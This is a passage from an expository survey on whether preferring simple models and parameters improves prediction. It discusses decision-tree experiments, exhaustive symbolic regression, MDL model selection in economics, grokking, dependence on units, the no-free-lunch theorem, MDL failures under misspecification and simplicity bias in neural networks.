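Murphy and Pazzani point out that these results don't contradict the Occam bound. The training sets were also too small for the bound to be useful. The correct tree takes up to 45 bits to describe, counting one bit per node for the shape of the tree, up to 2.3 bits per test for the feature and one bit per leaf for the class, while the 20 training labels take only 20 bits. Murphy and Pazzani still recommend simple trees to a learner who knows nothing about the target.

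### Making trees larger

In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996), Webb added tests to finished decision trees. The trees came from C4.5, a standard program that stops adding tests once a tree fits the training data well enough. As a result, some leaves cover large regions that contain no training examples.

Webb's program looks for these empty regions and checks whether to give them a different class, based on training examples that resemble them in some respect. It scores each class as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of relevant examples and P is the number in that class. In Webb's illustration, three out of three examples support the current class, for a score of 0.80, and five out of five support another class, for a score of 0.86. The program therefore adds a test to the tree that changes the class of the empty region but not how the tree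 classifies any training example.

Webb tried this on 13 data sets, randomly splitting each into training and test examples 100 times. The number of nodes (tests and leaves) typically rose by about 50%. Accuracy on the test examples rose significantly in 15 of 26 comparisons and fell significantly in two. The splits reuse the same examples, so the significance tests probably overstate the evidence, and the largest gain was only 1.6 percentage points. But average accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 data sets.

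The same experiments also contain evidence in favor of smaller trees. C4.5 can prune a tree by removing branches that don't seem to improve its accuracy, and pruning raised average accuracy on nine of the 13 data sets. The table shows the results for a diabetes data set.

| Tree | Nodes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 164.8 | 70.2% |
| Unpruned, with Webb's tests | 238.8 | 71.3% |
| Pruned | 112.0 | 72.2% |
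| Pruned, with Webb's tests | 163.9 | 72.8% |

The pruned tree with Webb's tests is almost the same size as the unpruned tree but 2.6 percentage points more accurate, so the choice of tests matters more here than their number.

Webb suggests that simple models often do well because simplicity tends to accompany other useful qualities, such as generality. Webb thinks we can prefer simple trees because they are easier to understand, but not because we expect them to be more accurate. The experiments support this for small additions to an existing tree, though pruning shows that removing complexity can also help.

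The measure of complexity matters too. Kolpakov fitted regression trees, which predict numbers, to noisy values of sin(4πx), and compared three penalties.

| Penalty on | Depth of the best tree | Error against the noise-free curve |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 8 | 1.21 |
| Size of the compressed file | 6 | 0.80 |
| Entropy of the leaves' shares of the data | 11 | 1.24 |

Of the three measures, the size of the compressed file is the closest to a description length, and penalising it gave the lowest error. One likely reason is that a penalty on depth doesn't discourage extra tests unless they make the tree deeper. But these figures come from a single run, and Kolpakov picked the best tree for each penalty using the noise-free test data, which isn't available in practice.

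### Formulas with coded constants

Symbolic regression searches for both a formula and its constants. Most programs randomly change and combine formulas, so they may miss the best one. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) avoids this by trying every formula up to a certain length.

Each formula is written as a list of symbols. The straight line θ₀x + θ₁, for example, becomes +, ×, θ₀, x, θ₁, which has five symbols. With eight kinds of symbol (x, a constant, inverse, +, −, ×, ÷ and power), there are 5.2 million valid formulas of up to ten symbols. Removing equivalent formulas left 119,861 whose constants had to be fitted to the data.

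Bartlett and colleagues compare the formulas by a description length that covers the formula, its constants and the residuals. A constant takes more bits if the fit depends on its precise value. They contrast this with AI Feynman, an earlier program that also draws on minimum description length but sets the precision of constants in advance.

We can apply a simple code of this kind to the ten points. There are eight kinds of symbol, so each symbol takes three bits. The list needs no end marker, because every operator takes a fixed number of arguments. We round constants to a grid with the best spacing, as we did earlier for the slope, and count the bits that rounding adds to the residuals. The code assumes that the slope lies between 0 and 1, the intercept between −1 and 1, and a constant prediction between 0 and 6.3.

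| Formula | Symbols | Bits for the formula | Bits for constants | Bits for the residuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 3 | 4.6 | 139.9 | 147.5 |
| θx | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 39.8 | 53.3 |
| θ₀x + θ₁ | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 39.8 | 62.3 |
| 1/(1/x + 1/x) | 6 | 18 | 0 | 40.2 | 58.2 |

The formula θx has the shortest description. Including an intercept adds nine bits and saves almost none on the residuals. The ninth-degree polynomial would need 37 symbols, or 111 bits, not counting its ten constants.

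The last formula equals 0.5x but contains no constants, which shows how a code for formulas can favor simple numbers by building them from the formula's structure. In this language the formula takes too many bits, and it would need roughly ten thousand points to get a lower total than θx. If we added a ninth symbol for the number 2, x ÷ 2 would take 9.5 bits, and its total of 49.7 bits would be the lowest. Whether the method selects the simple slope therefore depends on which numbers the language includes.

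Bartlett and colleagues applied their method to measurements of the universe's expansion rate at different times and found about 40 formulas that described the data more economically than the Friedmann equation, the standard formula in cosmology. They conclude that these data do not uniquely favour the standard model. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) reports that the method also found better formulas than the standard ones for two other problems in physics, including one about the rapid expansion of the early universe.

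"Better" here means a shorter description of the same data, not a better result on new data. The 40 formulas may nearly agree where there are measurements and differ widely elsewhere. Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to measuring the complexity of the parameters themselves. But when a constant appears directly as a number, the bits it takes depend on the precision it needs, so 0.5 and 0.51402… take about the same number.

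### Theories of human choice

Two theories can have the same number of parameters but differ in how many patterns of data they can fit. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, studies this problem in economics. He uses a form of MDL in which the penalty for a theory is

COMP = log Σ (highest probability the theory can give to y)

where the sum runs over every data set y that could have occurred. A theory that can fit many different data sets well has a high COMP.

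Cueva illustrates this with a game in which each player has eight possible strategies. Suppose a theory gives a probability of 1 to any strategy it allows and ⅛ to any other. If it allows one strategy, the probabilities sum to 1 + 7 × ⅛ = 1.875, and COMP is 0.9 bits. If it allows four, COMP is 2.2 bits. A one-parameter theory of altruism and a two-parameter theory of inequity aversion both allow three strategies, so both have a COMP of 1.9 bits.

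Cueva's main example compares two theories of how people value lotteries. In expected utility theory, people value an amount of money x as (ω + x)^α. In the dual theory, they treat a probability p as if it were exp[−δ(−ln p)^γ]. Each theory has two parameters. He simulated people's valuations of 50 lotteries 10,000 times under each theory, and checked how often different criteria identified the theory that produced the data.

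| True theory | COMP (bits) | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.7 | 48% | 48% | 68% | 99% |
| Dual theory | 7.4 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes each parameter by the same amount as Rissanen's original criterion. AIC and BIC each penalize both theories equally, so they choose the one that fits better. When the data come from expected utility theory, the dual theory is flexible enough to fit them about as well as the true theory does, so these criteria do no better than chance. MDL takes the dual theory's extra flexibility into account.

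The true theory does not always predict best, though. Cross-validation repeatedly fits a theory to part of the data and tests it on the rest, so it measures prediction directly. It chose the wrong theory in 32% of the expected-utility simulations. According to Cueva, the data barely determine the parameters of expected utility theory, so its predictions are unstable and the false dual theory can predict better. When MDL selects the true theory in such cases, the predictions may be worse than those of the dual theory.

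COMP also depends on the experiment, not only on the theory. In a version with one parameter per theory, Cueva restricted the lotteries to a narrow range of payoffs. This reduced the COMP of expected utility theory from 3.6 bits to 0.3, because changing α then hardly affected its predictions. The COMP penalty is the same for α = 0.5 and α = 0.51402…, so it gives no reason to prefer simple values.

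On real data from 179 people in an earlier experiment, MDL most often chose a theory with one parameter (86 people), while cross-validation most often chose one with four (78 people). Nobody knows which theory is true for these people, so the result shows that MDL favours simpler theories but not that it is right to do so.

### Linear models and Gaussian processes

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found delayed generalisation in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict the value at a new point from the values at similar training points.

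In the linear experiment, a model was trained on only two examples to predict whether a number x was positive. Its inputs were x, x², x³ and sin(100x), but it needed only x. Miller and colleagues set the initial weights to 0.9 for the three unnecessary inputs and 0.0005 for x. When they used weight decay, the model classified the training examples correctly long before it did well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. They saw no grokking without weight decay.

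With four weights but only two training examples, gradient descent on the training error can change the weights in only two independent directions. Any part of the initial weights outside these directions remains until weight decay removes it, which is why a penalty helps here. The penalty improved predictions mostly by correcting a problem that the unusual initial weights had created.

One of the Gaussian-process tasks had 40 inputs, of which only three mattered. During training, the model learned to ignore the other 37. Again there was no grokking without the complexity term, which here measures how far the fitted model departs from a prior. In a separate sine-wave task, grokking occurred only when training started from settings with low error and high complexity.

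Miller and colleagues propose that training first finds a complex solution that fits the training data, and the penalty then slowly moves it towards a simpler one that generalises. Their experiments support the claim that penalties can cause delayed generalisation, but don't independently test their assumption that simpler solutions generalise better on these tasks.

They also derive the L2 penalty as an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity:

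1. If a source produces symbols independently at random, the expected complexity per symbol of a long string approaches the entropy of the source.
2. Assume that each weight W comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, rounded to a grid with spacing t. Its probability is then about (t/√(2π)) e^(−W²/2).
3. The negative logarithm of this probability is W²/2 plus a constant. For N weights, the estimated complexity is therefore (N/2) E[W²] plus a constant, so lowering the sum of squares lowers the estimate.

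The last step is not quite right as a statement about entropy, because if the distribution is fixed, E[W²] is always 1 and the entropy doesn't depend on the weights that training finds. The derivation works better as a statement about code length. In a code based on this normal distribution, a weight w takes 0.72w² bits plus a constant, which gives an upper bound on K.

This bound can be very loose. With 16 binary places, the constant is 17.3 bits per weight, so the bound for a million weights that all equal 1 is about 18 million bits, even though their K is very low. The L2 penalty is therefore a description length for weights that look like independent random draws, and it ignores any patterns in them.

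### Results by model class

| Model class | Measure of simplicity | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Number of coefficients | Polynomials of different degrees (Nannen) | Error on new data was lowest at an intermediate degree |
| Classification trees | Number of tests | All trees that fit the training data (Murphy and Pazzani) | The smallest trees were best for simple targets, but often not for complex ones |
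| Classification trees | Number of nodes | Trees with and without extra tests (Webb) | Larger trees were slightly more accurate on most data sets |
| Regression trees | Depth, compressed size or leaf entropy | Three penalties (Kolpakov) | Compressed size gave the lowest error in one run |
| Symbolic formulas | Bits for the formula and its constants | 5.2 million formulas (Bartlett and colleagues) | About 40 had shorter descriptions than the standard equation, on the same data |
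| Theories of choice | Range of data a theory can fit | MDL, AIC, BIC and cross-validation (Cueva) | MDL was much better at identifying the simpler theory when it was true |
| Linear models and Gaussian processes | Size of the weights or distance from a prior | Training with and without the penalty (Miller and colleagues) | Grokking occurred only with the penalty |

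## When does preferring simple parameters make predictions worse?

On the ten points from y = 0.5x plus noise, preferring slopes with few binary places helped because 0.5 has only one, which was partly luck in the choice of units. The preference can also fail when the true parameters have no short description, when none of the candidate models is true, or when a simple cue fits the training data but a more complex one predicts better. Surprisingly, the remedy when no candidate is true is a stronger preference for simplicity.

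### Units and encodings

Suppose we measure x in units 0.7 times as long. Every x-value is divided by 0.7, so the true slope falls from 0.5 to 0.35, which has no finite binary expansion. The least-squares slope changes by the same factor, so its predictions stay the same. The two-part code now selects 0.375, which takes six bits and corresponds to a slope of 0.536 in the original units.

| Method | Units of x | Slope in the original units | Expected squared error |
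|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part code | Original | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| Two-part code | 0.7 as long | 0.536 | 0.209 |
| Least squares | Either | 0.514 | 0.168 |

The data, the model and the code are the same, but the two-part code has gone from beating least squares to losing to it.

The search for the parameters of the two differential equations has the same weakness. The rates were 5 and 1, but they become 3.5 and 0.7 if we measure time in units 0.7 times as long. With four bits for the fraction, the nearest value to 0.7 is 0.6875, so the correct string changes from 0101000000010000 to 0011100000001011. A search that tries values with the fewest binary places first reaches 5 and 1 within 256 candidates, but it tries at least 12,288 others before 3.5 and 0.6875. The second rate is also off by almost 2%. Even in the original units, a similar problem arises if we describe the first equation by its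 time constant, 1/5, instead of its rate, because 1/5, like 0.7, has no finite binary expansion.

Ridge regression also depends on units. The usual fix is to rescale each input to a standard deviation of 1. For the ten points, that would change the slope from 0.5 to 1.436…, so rescaling removes the round numbers that an algorithmic code relies on.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem, whose constant is the length of a compiler between the two languages. For a change of units, the compiler only has to multiply by 0.7. Suppose we write each parameter as a fraction, using the earlier self-delimiting code for the numerator and denominator. Then 5/1 and 1/1 take 8 bits in total, while the rescaled values, 7/2 and 7/10, take 20. The 12 extra bits are exactly enough to state the factor 7/10 once. A program could reuse that factor for every parameter, so those 12 bits would hardly matter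 in a model with a million parameters.

The additive constants in the invariance theorem matter a great deal for 16-bit strings. Any such string can be written in 25 bits, with 16 for the digits and nine for the length, so no two differ in complexity by more than 25 bits. If two languages can disagree by up to c bits about the complexity of each string, the theorem guarantees that they rank two strings the same way only when the strings' complexities differ by more than 2c bits. A 13-bit compiler between the languages is therefore enough to remove the guarantee for every pair.

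A better reply is to choose parameters that don't depend on the units. The ratio of the two rates is 5 whatever the unit of time, so changing the unit wouldn't affect a preference for simple ratios. But this works for only one of the two parameters, because the other still has to set the time scale.

### True parameters that are not simple

Carbon-14 decays at a rate of about 0.000121 per year. As with many measured rates, we have no reason to expect a round number, since the length of a year has nothing to do with the nucleus.

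Preferring simple parameters can make predictions only slightly worse, as it did for the two-part code when the true slope was 0.514, and more data would correct that code's choice. More data may never correct the choice of a search with a fixed tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.17, the search will keep stopping at a slope of 0.5 however much data we collect, because the expected error at that slope is only 0.168.

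Hernández-Orozco and colleagues argue that numbers of interest tend to be simple, citing π and e as examples. They report that the BDM values of π and e at 32 bits of accuracy are about 15 and 7 bits below the average for random strings. But two famous constants are not a fair sample of fitted parameters. BDM also can't detect the rule that generates π, so the gaps may be due to chance.

*Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (Dingle, 2022) gives a more general argument. It starts with a finite set X of candidates of size n and a function f that scores them. A program can produce any candidate as follows.

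1. List all the candidates in a fixed order.
2. Score each one with f, and sort them from best to worst.
3. Print the candidate at rank r.

The complexity of the candidate at rank r therefore satisfies

K(xᵣ|n) ≤ K(X|n) + K(f) + K(r|n) + constant

If the set of candidates X and the scoring function f are both simple, the best candidate must be simple too, because we can identify it by its rank of 1, which takes almost no bits to state. For example, if X contains all strings of n bits and f counts the ones, the best string is n ones in a row.

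For fitted parameters, however, f is the training error, and a program can't compute the training error without the training data. K(f) therefore includes the complexity of the data, and the inequality gives only the weak limit that applies to any trained weights. Dingle describes a similar exception in the problem of assigning n people to n jobs, given a table of how well each person suits each job. The table has n² entries, so the scoring function is usually complex and the best assignment need not be simple. The argument works better when a simple physical law or design goal determines the parameters.

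Preferring simple parameters has two further limits. The worst candidate is simple too, because it can be specified by its rank just as easily as the best. An optimum with low Kolmogorov complexity may also still look irregular, which Dingle considers possible in chaotic systems. An ordinary complexity estimate would then rate it as complex, and the search would reach it late.

Simple behaviour in nature does not imply simple parameters. In *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) studied the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with μx(1 − x). They drew a million random values of μ and of the starting point, and recorded each run as a string of 25 bits showing whether each successive value was at least 0.5. With μ between 0 and 4, the upper limit on a string's probability fell about 60-fold for every ten bits of added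 complexity. With μ between 3.57 and 4, where chaos occurs, it fell only about 2.5-fold, and at μ = 4 the bias towards simple strings disappeared. The tent map and the Bernoulli map showed no such bias.

Part of the effect has an ordinary explanation, since any μ up to 2 gives only zeros and any μ from 2 to about 3.3 gives only ones. The simple strings also came from values of μ with random digits, so they are evidence for simple outputs, not for simple parameters.

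### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996 implies that, when we know nothing about the problem and count every possible problem equally, preferring simple parameters doesn't improve predictions on average. Averaged over all ways of labelling a set of inputs with two classes, every learner is right on 50% of the inputs it hasn't seen. This is because for any labelling, there is another that agrees on the training examples and disagrees everywhere else. A learner that scores 90% on unseen inputs under one labelling scores 10% under the other, so whatever a preference for simplicity gains on some labellings, it loses on others.

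Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that this average gives almost all its weight to random labels, which nobody could learn. They prove a version of the theorem that shows why. Suppose 10,000 inputs have random yes-or-no labels. Encoding the labels by guessing takes one bit each. With 95% probability, no classifier with a 1,000-bit description can encode them in fewer than about 0.90 bits each, ignoring a small constant.

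Real labels can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tables of data and of the CIFAR photographs. Most of the compressed labels were far smaller than a plain list of the labels, even counting the bits for the network. They also turned rows of tables into images, with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. Bounds based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy, although the images had no spatial structure.

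Language models showed a related bias towards simple sequences. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The average probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula. The bias was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3 than in the smallest. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences more often than irregular ones.

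This is a good answer to the claim that no general preference can be justified, but it gives much less guidance on which code to use or how strongly to weight it. Compressible data need not have simple parameters. For example, 10,000 points from y = 0.514x plus noise are highly compressible. Encoding the slope takes a dozen or so bits and saves thousands, yet a preference for rounder slopes could still make the predictions worse.

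A more practical reply is to use held-out data to choose how strong the preference should be. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 validation examples to choose among 100 million models, the validation error would be within 3.4 percentage points of the test error with 99% probability. Choosing among a few thousand codes or values of λ is even safer. However, small data sets have few examples to spare for validation.

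### When no candidate is true

More data doesn't always correct a poor choice of code, as Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004; journal version 2007). In their example, one classifier is wrong 20% of the time, but MDL keeps choosing others that are wrong up to 36% of the time, no matter how much data there is. Bayesian methods, which weight each candidate by its prior probability and by how probable it makes the data, can fail in the same way.

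The example has one good classifier and an endless list of bad ones, each of which reads a single yes-or-no feature. In one version, the bad classifiers have an error rate of 35%. They all get the easy 30% of data points right, and on the other 70% each guesses at random, independently of the others.

With 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. The chance that a given bad classifier classifies all of them correctly is 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, but the list is endless, so one of roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ probably does. An efficient code for whole numbers gives its position in about 7,000 bits, plus a few dozen to mark the end. Naming the good classifier takes almost no bits, but correcting its roughly 2,000 mistakes takes about 7,220. The lucky classifier has the shorter total description, so MDL chooses it. Both lengths grow in proportion to the data, so adding examples doesn't help.

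The two-part code treats the chosen classifier's mistakes as random noise unrelated to the inputs. Here that is false for every candidate, which statisticians call misspecification. When it is true for one of them, MDL eventually finds the best classifier.

The Occam bound still holds in the example. It limits the lucky classifier's error to about 0.49 and the good one's to about 0.22, so a rule that minimises the bound picks the good one. Grünwald and Langford proved that this rule always approaches the best available error. MDL's choice also depends on the code. The self-delimiting code used earlier takes about twice as many bits for large numbers, so the lucky classifier would need 14,000 bits and MDL would reject it.

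More generally, we can multiply the classifier's description length by λ. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) derives the worst error that MDL can approach for every λ, whatever the code and the data. These are the values from its formulas when the best candidate has 20% error and a short description.

| λ | Worst error with unlimited data |
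|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.2% |
| 1 (the ordinary two-part code) | 39.4% |
| 2 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 22.4% |
| In proportion to √n | 20% |
| More than 10n | 50% |

The ordinary two-part code therefore penalises complexity too little for the worst case. With n = 10,000 examples, a λ of √n means that each extra bit in the classifier's description has to save 100 bits on the labels. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026) extended these results to continuous parameters in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*. They found that raising λ is equivalent to changing the prior on the noise level as the data grow, and that no fixed prior on the noise level has the same effect.

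These are worst cases over all codes, and codes based on program length can do better. As λ approaches zero, MDL returns the simplest exact fit, and with a bad code its error can approach 100%. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) studies the shortest program that fits the data exactly. According to Zhu and Srebro, that program's error follows the same curve as the ordinary two-part code's worst case, which limits it to 39.4% here. A program can always combine the good classifier with a list of its mistakes, so it never needs more than about 0.72 bits per label. This is one of the few theoretical reasons to prefer program length to an arbitrary code.

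Misspecification can also cause overfitting in ordinary regression. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which about half the points lay exactly at (0, 0). The rest had x-values between −1 and 1 and y-values that were noise around zero. The best prediction is therefore y = 0 everywhere, which is what the simplest model predicts. Yet with 100 points and polynomials of up to degree 50, standard Bayesian averaging gave a wiggly curve that predicted badly.

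The points at (0, 0) cause a problem because the models assume the same amount of noise everywhere. A mixture of many curves that agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere can reproduce the uneven noise. Such a mixture encodes the data in fewer bits than any single curve, even though its average predicts y less well.

The repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η by checking how well the model predicts each new data point. In this example it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In a two-part code, an η of 0.4 corresponds to a λ of 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the repair also strengthens the preference for simplicity. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that the problem still needs study on real data.

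The failure with unlimited data can happen only when there are infinitely many candidates. Two 8-bit parameters allow only 65,536, so with enough examples, none of the bad ones will fit by luck. A network with a million weights has so many candidates that, in practice, there may never be enough examples to prevent this.

### Simple cues that mislead

Neural networks can also rely on a simple cue and ignore better ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests this with data sets built for the purpose. It measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes.

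In one data set, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard networks trained on these images reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Swapping the photographs between images had no effect on their predictions, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%, so the photographs were learnable too.

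In another data set, the simple cue was less accurate than the complex ones. One of the 50 inputs separated the classes with a single threshold, but could classify at most 95% of examples correctly. Each of the other 49 could give perfect accuracy, but the classes alternated across seven bands of its values. Networks trained on only those 49 inputs reached 100% accuracy, while networks trained on all 50 relied on the single threshold and got 94 to 95% of the test examples right. Their training accuracy was 98 to almost 100%, so their simplicity bias hadn't prevented overfitting either. Tuning the training settings, including weight decay, did not help. Using ensembles of networks or training on inputs altered to cause errors also failed to make networks use the complex cues in these kinds of data.

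A two-part code should do better on the second data set. The simple input leaves about 10% of the labels undetermined, so encoding the labels of 10,000 examples would take about 1,000 extra bits. A seven-band rule has six thresholds instead of one, which adds perhaps 50 bits. The problem is therefore how gradient descent reaches a solution. Minimising description length would favour the better cue, if we could do it.

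That reply doesn't work for the digits and photographs. Both cues fit the training data perfectly, so the two-part code would also choose the digits, and nothing in that data shows that this is a mistake. If digits and photographs no longer match in new images, the Occam bound no longer applies, because it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined this bias for networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also hurt accuracy on some groups of examples because they are harder for the model to learn, even when the groups are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut.

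Mingard and colleagues note that too strong a bias toward simplicity makes complex functions hard to find, but they couldn't strengthen the bias to test this. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether weakening it would help. They replaced the usual ReLU activation function with one learned for each task, made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop changed the function to reduce validation error. They measured a trained network's complexity by adding up how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

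On image classification, the learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When networks had to predict the digit as a number instead of a category, the learned functions did clearly better and the networks were more complex. On 16 tabular datasets, the learned functions closed the gap with decision trees, which often outperform ordinary networks on such data. On arithmetic tasks that show grokking, they could remove the delay before the network generalised.

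These networks did best at a level of complexity that depended on the task, like the decision trees that improved with size when the target was complex. On some of the tables, simple functions were still the most accurate. Complexity doesn't account for all the gains. On photographs of house numbers, networks with learned functions and networks with ReLU differed in accuracy even at the same measured complexity, so the search had also found useful biases of some other kind.
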